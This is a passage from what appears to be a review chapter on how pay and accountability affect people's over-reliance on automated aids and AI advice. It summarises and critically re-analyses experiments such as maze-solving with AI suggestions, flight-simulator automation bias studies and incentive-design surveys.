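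The experimenter can prevent this by giving participants enough money at the start to cover likely losses. Participants may then feel each deduction as a loss of their own money. Kaur and colleagues point to prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk which holds that people are more sensitive to losses than to equal gains. They also warn that heavy penalties may discourage people from taking part.

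When participants have several tasks, the pay for each one affects how much attention they give the automation. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 matrix, a right decision about a container was worth four points more than a wrong one, the value of two and two-thirds orders. Their later paper, *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, kept the two-point deduction for a wrong decision but dropped the reward for a right one, which reduced the difference to one and a third orders. Misses and false alarms still carried equal penalties, so the change did not affect which alarms were worth obeying, but it halved the value of a correct alarm decision relative to ordering. Any comparison of checking rates between the two experiments would have to allow for this.

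### The Incentive-Tuning review

Kaur and colleagues reviewed how common these schemes are, starting from an existing list of 81 papers up to 2021. They searched the proceedings of six computing and AI conferences up to November 2023, which brought the total to more than 160. They kept 97 papers that evaluated how people recruited through crowdsourcing platforms made decisions with AI. They excluded studies that used only students or an organisation's own employees, so the review does not describe pay in cockpit simulator studies or in most psychology laboratories.

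Of the 97 papers, 83 mentioned base pay and 52 mentioned a bonus. Forty-seven mentioned both, which leaves 36 that mentioned only base pay (the review's text gives 41, which does not fit its own totals). Eight papers did not mention incentives at all. Participants in those studies may still have been paid, but readers cannot tell what any pay rewarded.

Kaur and colleagues sort bonuses into three types, based on performance, completion or luck. Performance bonuses were the most common and usually rewarded accuracy. Completion bonuses, such as 25 cents for filling in a survey, work like a flat fee. The luck-based category includes a study that picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. Accuracy still raised participants' average earnings in that study, whereas a pure raffle would give them no reason to try.

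Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts. Only five papers discussed how participants were told about the scheme, and only 12 considered how incentives might have affected the results. Yet 36 papers gave a purpose for the incentives, such as motivating performance or simulating stakes, so many researchers apparently assumed that the money had achieved its purpose.

The review recommends a five-step procedure:

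1. Decide what the payment is for, including which behaviour it should encourage.
2. Set a fair base payment, using minimum wages, platform guidelines, earlier studies or a pilot.
3. Decide whether to add a bonus and, if so, how large it should be, what it should reward and how performance should translate into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

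Kaur and colleagues also provide a template for reporting the scheme and a public repository of schemes from published studies. They have not tested whether following the procedure produces better data, and they leave that to future work.

They illustrate the third step with a trip-planning study that paid £8 an hour plus 20p for each accurate response. They consider paying a larger bonus for being right when the AI is wrong, which would discourage participants from following it blindly. They decide against it because the study set out to measure how appropriately people rely on AI, and the bonus would encourage the behaviour being measured. They prefer to reward overall accuracy, while acknowledging that this may permit over-reliance. But an accuracy bonus also influences reliance, as the follower's extra 20 cents shows. Since no payment is neutral, researchers who want to know how people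 treat automation at work can choose one that resembles the consequences in that job, and report it fully enough for others to judge the resemblance.

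## What payment does to reliance on automation

Experimenters can change how much money depends on a correct answer, or keep the total the same and change what earns it. Holstein and colleagues did the second in *When Thinking Pays Off*, paying extra for correct answers that people reached alone. They intended the bonus to offset the effort of thinking. In their model, that effort leads people to accept advice somewhat worse than their own judgement, even if they know exactly how good both are.

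### Paying people to work without the AI

The researchers recruited 180 people online and assigned 60 to each of three payment schemes: a baseline, a static bonus for working alone on any image, and a dynamic bonus for working alone only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or moved to a second screen to choose a category themselves. Working alone used up limited time, so a participant who lingered over one image might not reach the last ones.

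People and the AI are about equally accurate on ten of the images. The AI is better on another ten, and people are better on the rest.

| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted where the AI is better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI answers accepted where both are equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI answers accepted where people are better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
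| Accuracy over all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made participants accept less of the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. The static bonus lowered acceptance by 44 percentage points on images where the AI was better than people, but by only 7 on images where people were better. The dynamic bonus lowered it by 21 and 9 points, respectively. Participants on the baseline scheme already rejected most of the AI's answers on images where people were better, probably because they could see the AI's confidence, so acceptance there had little room to fall.

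Participants who chose to work alone sometimes still gave the AI's answer. It disappeared on the second screen, but they could remember it, enter it as their own and collect the bonus. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of this behaviour at 45 per cent under the static bonus, 32 per cent under the dynamic one and 17 per cent under the baseline, where it earned nothing extra. Some of these matches must have been honest, since any two correct answers to the same image are identical. But several participants admitted choosing to "solve" images just for the money, so the fall in acceptance overstates the fall in reliance on the AI.

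Overall acceptance reportedly fell from 50.5 per cent to 13.0 per cent under the static bonus and 19.9 per cent under the dynamic one, very large drops of 1.59 and 1.34 standard deviations. The 13.0 per cent is lower than the static group's rate on any of the three kinds of image, which would be impossible for a plain average. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose behaviour varied less, including any who never accepted an answer. Even so, the rates in the table leave little doubt that the bonuses reduced acceptance.

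The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point (0.09 standard deviations), with a t statistic of 5.04. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, a difference of that size gives a t of about 0.5, well below the 2 or so that researchers usually look for. The gain on images where people were better was larger, from 49.9 to 57.3 per cent, but its t in an ordinary comparison would still be only about 1.4. Participants on the dynamic bonus also found the task more demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person on the dynamic bonus, compared with 16.3 under the baseline.

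The maximum pay was the same under every scheme, so the experiment shows that people respond to what they are paid for. It does not show what they would do if an error cost them more.

### Larger rewards for correct answers

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of payment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose whether to over-rely on AI by weighing costs against benefits, and that over-reliance is not an unavoidable product of cognitive bias. Solving a task alone or checking the AI's answer takes more effort than simply accepting the answer, but yields more correct answers. On this account, people should make that effort more often when checking becomes easier or a correct answer becomes more valuable.

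One set of experiments used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested one of the exits, usually with 80 per cent accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the exit unaided was hard work, but not in the small ones, which people could solve at a glance. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to follow and helped no more than no explanation. In one version the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

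The fourth of their five studies varied the benefit. All 114 participants attempted large mazes, earning 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when paid 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.41 to 1.46. The highlighted route, which made errors easier to see, had an effect of 2.47 on what appears to be the same scale. If so, its effect was larger than that of the fiftyfold increase in pay.

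Vasconcelos and colleagues analysed only wrong suggestions in that study, so the results do not show whether the larger bonus also led people to reject correct ones. It may not have, because anyone who traces a maze to its exit knows whether the AI was right and will agree with a correct suggestion. But a participant who grew suspicious without tracing the route could still have rejected good advice.

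The study is also limited because each participant apparently saw only two wrong suggestions at each rate of pay. The same people also worked at both rates, so 1 cent may have felt insulting next to 50, which would widen the difference.

A fifth study, with 76 participants, used credits to measure how much an explanation was worth to people. Participants could earn 100 credits for attempting a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or 50 for attempting it with an explanation as well. If they took the explanation, the next offer for that option fell to 25 credits, and if they declined it, the offer rose to 75. After five choices, the gap between the final offer and 100 showed how much the person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones. In the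 medium mazes 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so 19 credits came to less than 2 cents. These choices support the claim that people put a price on mental effort, but the study did not test whether paying them more changes their reliance.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used questions that participants could answer only from memory, unlike a maze, where all the evidence is on the screen. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and the researchers chose details that their AI system almost always got wrong. Participants could also decline to answer. In three of the experiments, with 2,508 people in total, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. For the other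 half, answers had no effect on pay.

| Share of six questions, without stakes → with stakes | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, AI available | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Correct, no AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Declined, AI available | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Declined, no AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

Participants consulted the AI less when money was at stake. The average fell from 5.44 of the six questions to 4.93 in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. They also gave more correct answers, but they were still far less accurate than people who had no AI, and far less willing to admit they did not know. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining to answer, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies. Stakes had a small effect and access to the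 AI had a large one, and the two effects were more or less independent.

The AI's bad advice increased participants' losses in Study 2. Participants who had both the AI and money at stake answered about 17 per cent of questions correctly, declined 2 per cent and got the rest wrong. Under the payment rule, that is a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. Without the AI, the loss was about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

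Participants' stated confidence helps explain why they kept answering. Under this rule, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. Participants with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, and someone that confident would expect to gain nearly 5 cents by answering. The money gave people a reason not to answer when they were in doubt, but the AI had removed most of their doubt.

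Nearly all the advice was wrong, so this design cannot show whether participants would still have followed good advice when stakes were added. The fall in requests suggests they would have missed at least some of it, since participants who did not ask could not have judged the answer first. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically and stakes still doubled the share of correct answers, so some participants must have overruled wrong answers they had seen. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere. But if the money had mainly encouraged searching, the people without AI should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did not.

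### When pay increases reliance

In the studies described so far, pay for accuracy reduced reliance, but *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) found that performance pay increased it. Almost 1,500 people estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. They received fixed pay, were paid for their own performance, or competed in a tournament. Reliance was higher under both kinds of performance pay than under fixed pay. A tournament prize can reward people for departing from advice that all their rivals follow, but it evidently did not lead them to rely less on the algorithm here.

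An earlier abstract of the same research, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts the result with experiments by Arkes and colleagues in 1986 and by Ashton in 1990, in which financial incentives made people use a helpful algorithm less. The incentives seemed to encourage people to put unproductive effort into their own judgements.

These results are consistent with each other if pay pushes people towards whatever they think will give the best answer. In the maze study, that meant tracing the route. In the price study, it may have meant deferring to an algorithm that people would otherwise have been reluctant to use. The older studies show that people can misjudge where their effort will help. Unlike the maze study, the price study by Greiner and colleagues cannot separate reliance on good advice from reliance on bad advice, because a price estimate is rarely simply right or wrong.

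In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) compared reliance on two simulated AI partners, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Participants were initially told that both were about 90 per cent reliable. The 80 participants, 75 of them on active military duty, came from the Naval Postgraduate School in California. In each of 100 trials, a participant predicted whether the next number in a sequence would be 1, 2 or 3, saw the AI partner's prediction and then made a final choice. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the partner's answer.

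All participants earned $0.40 per correct response. Half knew this beforehand and saw their earnings throughout the task, while the other half learned of it afterwards. This varied the incentive without paying one group less than another. The experimenters also put half of the participants through a standard procedure for inducing stress, which raised their cortisol and reported anxiety.

Neither knowing about the pay nor stress had a significant overall effect on reliance. Participants relied more on the better partner, whether or not they knew they were being paid.

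McGuire and Bernkopf did find effects among the 63 men. Under high stress, men who knew about the pay relied more on the 90 per cent partner than men who did not, by about 1.5 standard deviations, while reliance on the 60 per cent partner hardly changed. If the finding is real, it is the most desirable response to pay in any of these experiments, because the money made the men more selective. But the comparison involved only 29 men. McGuire and Bernkopf analysed men separately because there were too few women to compare the sexes, and they reported the men's results where these differed from the combined ones. Picking out subgroups like this makes chance findings more likely. Finding an effect among 63 men but not among 17 women is also poor evidence that the sexes differ, because the same effect could easily go undetected in so small a group.

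Across the whole sample, participants who knew about the pay rated the better partner as more reliable, closer to its true 90 per cent, and reported more trust in it. They rated the poorer partner no differently than other participants did. They also took longer to reject a partner's advice than to accept it, which McGuire and Bernkopf interpret as more deliberate thinking. Knowing about the pay seems to have helped people notice how good the better partner was, and so trust it more, without reliably changing their reliance.

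Even these measures do not distinguish between each partner's right and wrong advice. Participants who relied on the 90 per cent partner mostly adopted correct answers, but they also adopted some errors and could not tell which predictions were wrong. McGuire and Bernkopf treat a reliance rate close to 90 per cent as well matched to that partner, but someone whose own guesses were much less accurate would probably have earned more by switching to its answer every time.

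### Bonuses that made no difference

The largest test of a bonus found that it had almost no effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures and planted errors in some of them. Each worker saw ten tables, and the analysis used the last seven, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. Half of the workers learned just before starting that the most accurate 10 per cent would receive £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned.

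The bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on the number of corrections. It did not reduce the share of wrong figures that workers accepted or change the share of correct figures that they rejected. Because Beck and colleagues measured both kinds of error, their result rules out the possibility that workers rejected more wrong figures but offset that gain by also rejecting more correct ones.

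Only one worker in ten won the £0.75 prize, so it was worth an average of 7.5p each, for a task that took about nine minutes on the tables alone. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may have been too low or may have seemed out of reach, but they also suggest that workers were already doing their best and that the task was simply hard. The error rates lend some support to this. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors in which digits had been changed and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules.

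Some of these workers had to enter the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than workers who did not have to. The chance of winning £0.75 did not change workers' behaviour, but this small amount of extra typing did. One reason may be that every correction required the typing, while the prize was only a remote chance at the end. But workers who had to supply the value also rejected fewer correct figures, so the requirement may have made them look again before objecting.

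Workers' attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than payment did. About half of the workers had completed a survey a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of its errors.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar null result. Raters working without AI were right 67.3 per cent of the time without a bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference well within chance. The experiment also tested two kinds of AI assistance. One supplied evidence, reasoning and the AI's judgement, while the other supplied only search results and evidence. With either kind, accuracy was slightly lower when raters had a bonus, again within chance. The bonus did not significantly reduce over-reliance, although the maze study had given the researchers reason to expect it would.

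*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, reports experiments in which 1,372 participants worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In these puzzles, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong, but a careful person can check it with a little arithmetic. Participants could consult an AI that hidden instructions had made either accurate or faulty. In the first experiment, accurate AI raised scores by 25 percentage points compared with having no AI, and faulty AI lowered them by 15. The third experiment added both payment for each item and feedback. Participants gained more from these when the AI was accurate, but faulty AI still lowered their scores. Because payment and feedback were added together, their separate effects cannot be determined from this experiment.

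### When more effort produces better answers

A bonus should help most when people miss errors for lack of effort, as in the large mazes, where anyone willing to trace the route could find the error. It does little for a worker who reads the emissions table carefully but misunderstands the accounting rules. That worker can respond to a bonus only by rejecting more figures in general, which changes their criterion but not their sensitivity.

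General research on incentives follows the same pattern. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied performance-based pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. When pay did help, it was often in judgement tasks where more effort produces better answers. Holstein and colleagues cite a later study of online work by Ho and colleagues, which also found that performance-based pay improved quality only in tasks that respond to effort. Holstein and colleagues also describe an experiment by Stone and Ziebart in which such pay led people to take longer and examine more information before deciding, as verification requires.

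People can perform worse with a very small bonus than with none. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) paid students a fixed fee for taking part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Students with no bonus answered about 28 correctly. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer got about 23, while those who earned one or three shekels got about 34. A tiny reward may make people see a task they would do willingly as a badly paid job.

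Their result makes the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues harder to interpret, because that study compared a 50-cent bonus with a 1-cent bonus and had no group without a bonus. If the 1-cent bonus discouraged people and made them check less well than they would have for flat payment, a 50-cent bonus would improve on flat payment by less than the study suggests. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues avoid this problem because they compared 10-cent stakes with no stakes.

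A null result does not always mean that the bonus was too small. Enke and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of large bonuses in *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, though without any automation. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that produce well-known reasoning errors, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The largest bonus, worth more than a month's income, made students spend about 40 per cent longer on the problems but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. The students were clearly trying harder, so low motivation cannot explain most of their errors.

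Anchoring resembles seeing an AI's answer before forming one's own, so larger stakes might fail there too. But the students in Nairobi had no quick way to find out they were wrong, whereas an operator who can read a second gauge does. Spending 40 per cent more time might be enough for that operator to catch the failure.

An experiment could test directly whether lack of effort limits error detection by offering a substantial bonus and planting both obvious and obscure errors. If it does, the bonus should help people catch the errors that a second look reveals, but not the obscure ones. Beck and colleagues planted both kinds, but their main analysis of the bonus combines them, and workers already caught about four in five of the easier errors. Such an experiment would also need plenty of correct advice, because a participant who rejects all advice would catch every error.

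## The experiment in which accountability reduced automation bias

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone else. Like a bonus, it gives participants something to lose, but something less definite than money, such as the other person's good opinion. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested its effect on students flying a simulated aircraft with an automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors.

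### Why having to explain oneself might help

A student who expects to explain their decisions can guess that someone will ask whether they checked the gauge, and the easiest way to have a good answer is to check it. If accountability makes people search for information themselves, it should reduce automation bias.

Psychologists had found such effects before anyone looked for them in work with automation. *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* (Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu, 2012), a report on future cockpits for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviews the evidence. People who know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves look for more information, examine their own reasoning more critically and settle less readily on the first plausible answer. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and others, accountable people gave less weight to whatever they had heard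 first, were less overconfident and were less inclined to attribute someone's behaviour to character while ignoring the circumstances.

An audience does not always make people think harder. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes another of Tetlock's experiments, in which people expected to defend their opinions to someone who disagreed. They either thought about those opinions in a more complex way or shifted them to suit the listener, which takes very little thought.

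Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and identified conditions under which accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking:

- People learn that they will be accountable before they decide. Someone who has already committed to an answer tends to look for ways to defend it.
- They do not know the audience's views, so they cannot simply say what it wants to hear.
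- They accept that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask.
- The audience is interested in how they reach the decision.

Wilkins points out that the second condition seldom holds at work, where employees usually know who will judge them. Lerner (2003), again with Tetlock, proposed a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse.

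The explanation for these conditions is less settled than the list suggests. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* examined whether accountability would stop people's own interests from biasing their judgements of others' moral character. It found no significant effect, and according to its discussion, a convincing theory of why accountability reduces bias "remains elusive". It also cites a meta-analysis of performance ratings, in which the effect of accountability varied greatly with whom the raters answered to and whether the study took place in a laboratory or a workplace. A result found with one audience may therefore not hold for another.

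### Answering for the result or for the method

People can be held accountable for whether a decision turned out well (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). A doctor who accepted a computer's diagnosis might have to explain why it was wrong, or say which test results they had read before accepting it.

This difference matters with automation because someone who never checks a good aid still usually gets good results. In the flight experiment that Skitka ran without accountability, the aid was silent or wrong on 12 of 100 events. If a supervisor asked for the result of one event chosen at random, a student who always followed the aid would be correct 88 per cent of the time. If the supervisor instead asked what the student had looked at, the student would have no good answer for any event. Process accountability should therefore reveal over-reliance more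 often than accountability for results.

However, outcome accountability can produce more accurate judgements than process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a ten-month tournament in which organisers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest. Those under outcome accountability, who answered for getting the forecast right, did better than those under process accountability, who answered for thinking in the right way, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters under process accountability shared their knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of people observing them. Forecasters under both were more accurate than those under process accountability alone and shared knowledge better than those under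 outcome accountability alone.

The best way to predict an election or a war is uncertain, so holding forecasters to a particular method may stop them from finding a better one. Students in the flight task don't face this uncertainty because they have a gauge that is always right, so the tournament is a poor guide to which kind of accountability would work best for them.

Responsibility differs from both because it is an obligation for a task or outcome that a person can have without expecting to explain themselves. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) told some people choosing between job applicants with an AI system's help that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers expected these people to verify the system's recommendations more thoroughly, but they did not. A warning that the system could make errors did increase verification. To support their prediction,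 the researchers cite the student flight experiment as showing that *responsibility* for performance or accuracy reduces automation bias. The failed prediction does not contradict that experiment, because its participants were accountable, whereas reminding people that a decision is theirs gives them no particular question to prepare for.

### What Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did

The students performed the monitoring and tracking tasks of a simulated flight with an automated aid. Twelve years later, Mosier, one of the three experimenters, summarised the design and results in her report for the aviation administration, where she described the groups as follows.

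| What the students answered for | Reported effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Accuracy | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Speed | No reduction reported |
| Nothing | Comparison group |

According to Mosier and colleagues, accountability also made students more vigilant, and students who verified more made fewer errors. Response times did not differ, and the researchers take this as a sign that checking took little time.

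The summary does not give the number of students, the wording used to make them accountable, the number of planted failures or the error rates in any group, all of which a reader needs to judge the experiment. It therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

If error rates in the accountability experiment resembled those in the laboratory's other experiments, the students who were not held accountable followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions and missed about a third of the unannounced events.

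In Skitka's experiment on training, students made 1.85 omission errors on average, with a standard deviation of 1.81, and about half made none. With that much variation, an experiment needs about 60 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of omission errors. A smaller experiment that found a significant difference would tend to exaggerate its size, because only an unusually large difference would reach significance.

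Skitka also remarked that in the group's earlier experiments, the training mentioned that participants could verify the aid's instructions but did not suggest that they must. If the accountability experiment did the same, students who were not held accountable could leave the gauges unread without breaking any rule. Accountability for accuracy may have worked partly because students would have to justify skipping a check that was otherwise optional.

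### Assigned accountability and felt accountability

Skitka and Mosier's group had been studying the question since at least 1994, when it published a one-page conference paper, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues). Two abstracts from 1996 describe results from both students and pilots. These abstracts differ from the later accounts in an important way.

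*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that participants who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also compares participants who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation with those who did not. In both the student experiment and the pilot experiment, those who felt accountable verified more and made fewer errors.

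An experimenter can attribute a difference in errors to the instructions if students were randomly assigned to them, but not if students were grouped by how accountable they felt. A conscientious student might feel accountable for any task they had agreed to do and also read the gauges carefully, without either causing the other. Students who caught several of the aid's mistakes might also be more willing to call themselves accountable on a questionnaire afterwards.

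Comparing people by the accountability they were assigned can give a different answer from comparing them by how accountable they felt. *Automation bias*, a study of pilots published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, found that assigned accountability made no significant difference to performance, but pilots who felt more accountable performed better.

For the students, the later accounts refer to the accountability condition to which they were assigned. The 2000 paper attributes the reduction to *making* participants accountable, and Mosier's summary attributes it to being *held* accountable. Neither 1996 abstract contradicts these statements, because neither reports students' performance by assigned group. The abstracts also do not establish whether their students were the same people as those in the 2000 paper. The experimental interpretation is better supported, but it rests on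 the later publication, and the abstracts cannot independently confirm it.

### What answering for speed adds

What the students were accountable for seems to have mattered. In the summary, Mosier attributes the reduction in errors only to accountability for accuracy and for overall performance. If students had simply become more alert because someone would examine their performance, those accountable for speed should have made fewer errors too.

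The inequality for deciding when to check predicts this pattern. Someone who will have to explain wrong decisions loses more from a missed failure (a higher L), so checking the gauge is more worthwhile. If they will have to explain slow responses instead, the time spent checking matters more (a higher k), so accountability for speed should leave checking unchanged or reduce it.

The evidence for that comparison is weaker than the prediction. Without the error rates, we can't tell whether the speed group made as many errors as the unaccountable students or made fewer, but not significantly so. Also, if response times really did not differ between any of the groups, students held accountable for speed did not respond any faster. They may already have been responding as fast as they could, or they may not have taken the demand seriously. In the second case, the experiment would not have compared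 two effective forms of accountability.

The experiment compared accountability for two outcomes, accuracy and speed, and did not compare accountability for outcomes with accountability for processes. Mosier and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the student and pilot studies together that accountability "for decision processes" may help to reduce automation bias. The student result supports a slightly different conclusion, that people check more when they are accountable for an outcome that depends on checking. The gauges in the laboratory's flight tasks were always right, so checking them was an obvious and reliable way for students to get accurate results. Demanding accurate results might make people anxious without improving their checking when evidence against the automation is ambiguous or hard to obtain.

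### Two errors with two explanations

The 2000 paper attributes omission errors to lapses of vigilance: students stopped watching closely for events on their own. It attributes commission errors to a combination of failing to take in the available information and believing that the aid's judgement was superior.

The explanation of omission errors is easier to accept. A student has to be watching the gauges to notice a red one that the aid hasn't mentioned. Distrusting the aid would not help, because it has sent no message. If accountability reduced omission errors, it must have done so mainly by making students watch the gauges more. The gauges were not too hard to read, since unaided students in the related experiment missed almost none of the same events.

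In research on attention, however, a vigilance decrement usually means a decline over time. To show one, the experimenters would have to find that students missed more events in later flights than in earlier ones. Skitka uses the term for the gap between aided and unaided students over a whole session. That gap could also arise if aided students decided at the start to leave the watching to the aid, and did so throughout. The correlation between omission errors and agreeing that the aid let them off-load responsibility fits this explanation at least as well.

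Commission errors are harder to interpret, partly because of how the experimenters scored them. In Skitka's experiment without accountability, a student made a commission error only by giving the response that the aid had recommended. A student who did nothing made no commission error, whether they had read the gauge and found it normal or had become suspicious of the aid. If the accountability experiment used the same rule, fewer commission errors could reflect better checking or a greater reluctance to act. Mosier's summary does not report how many correct responses students gave when the aid was right, which would help to distinguish the two explanations, since reluctant students would also have ignored good instructions.

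The link between verification and fewer errors supports better checking as the explanation, but how strongly depends on how the experimenters measured verification, which the summary does not describe. Button presses alone would not show whether a student looked at a gauge. An eye tracker would, as would a display on which students had to open each reading. Students' own estimates of how often they had looked would be much weaker evidence, especially if they expected to have to justify themselves.

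The claim about belief in the aid has some support from the 39 students in the experiment without accountability whose answers Skitka analysed. Students who agreed that the aid helped them respond more accurately made more commission errors (a correlation of .59), but they also made more omission errors (.44). With only 39 students, these correlations are too imprecise to tell apart, so they do not show what the 2000 paper's division would suggest, that belief in the aid matters specifically for commission errors. The belief was also partly true, since the aided students gave more correct responses overall than the unaided ones.

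Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −.35 for omissions and −.44 for commissions. Skitka calls the results "somewhat contradictory" because she reads them as showing that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Unless her table mislabels the measure, the negative signs mean the opposite, and there is no contradiction. Students with a lower opinion of the aid relied on it less, which supports the account in the 2000 paper. But the students gave these estimates after the flights, so those who had caught more wrong instructions may have given higher estimates for that reason.

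None of this shows that students read a gauge, understood it and then deferred to the aid. Skitka designed a separate set of studies to isolate that possibility. Participants read about situations in an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power plant where an automated system and a conventional instrument might disagree. The description gave each one's reliability as 99, 80 or 50 per cent. Nobody could overlook the instrument, so anyone who preferred a less reliable automated system was discounting evidence they had seen. However, the design removed the effort of looking, so it cannot establish how often students in the flight task looked at the gauge.

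The laboratory's training experiment gives better grounds for separating the two errors, because explaining automation bias to students reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. An explanation can correct an exaggerated belief in the aid, or remind students to check its message against a gauge when it appears. It is less likely to keep someone watching a display for half an hour when no message appears. Accountability, which lasts as long as the student expects to be questioned, reduced both kinds of error.

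### An experimenter as the audience

A student experiment meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than others. Students are likely to accept that an experimenter may ask about their performance, and the demand comes before the flights. But the experimenter's views are fairly easy to guess. If the students knew, as those in the related experiments did, that only the gauges were always right, they could work out which source the experimenter would expect them to have used. Some of the extra checking may therefore have been conformity. That would be good enough for an employer who only wants people to read the gauges, but it would not show that accountability made the students more self-critical.

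Wilkins objects that earlier accountability research relied on an authority figure who was present during the experiment. He argues that people comply with authority, and that most workers do not have a supervisor beside them all day. The strength of this objection depends on where the experimenter sat. In Skitka's experiment without accountability, the experimenter gave the instructions and then moved to a separate station while the student worked alone. If the accountability experiment used the same arrangement, students were responding to a conversation they expected to have later, which is closer to the situation of a worker awaiting a review.

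Other results from the laboratory bear on whether an order or a companion alone would be enough. Ordering students to verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, but with only 32 crews in each group, the effect could be anything from a slight increase to a reduction of about one and a half errors. An order might therefore work nearly as well as accountability. Adding a co-pilot made no significant difference either, but the co-pilot was not much of an audience, because the pilot did not have to explain anything to the co-pilot, who was also busy with a set of 75 multiplication problems.

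The student experiment shows that a laboratory can change reliance without paying more or simulating danger. The students presumably risked little more than an awkward conversation with a stranger, yet that was enough to reduce their over-reliance on the aid. Some of the over-reliance in ordinary experiments may therefore arise because participants know that nobody will ask them about it. It is unclear how long the effect lasts. Wilkins notes that most accountability experiments are short, and a worker who has passed a hundred reviews without a difficult question may stop preparing for the next one.

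Students who are held accountable for accuracy also learn what the experimenter considers important. They have to divide their attention between tracking a moving circle and watching gauges, and they could infer that they should give more of it to the gauges. Telling students that accuracy mattered most might have had the same effect. To separate the effect of accountability from the effect of that instruction, an experimenter could give both groups the instruction and tell only one to expect an interview. The experimenter should also measure tracking performance, because students who give more attention to the gauges may fly the aircraft less well.

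## When accountability does and does not change reliance

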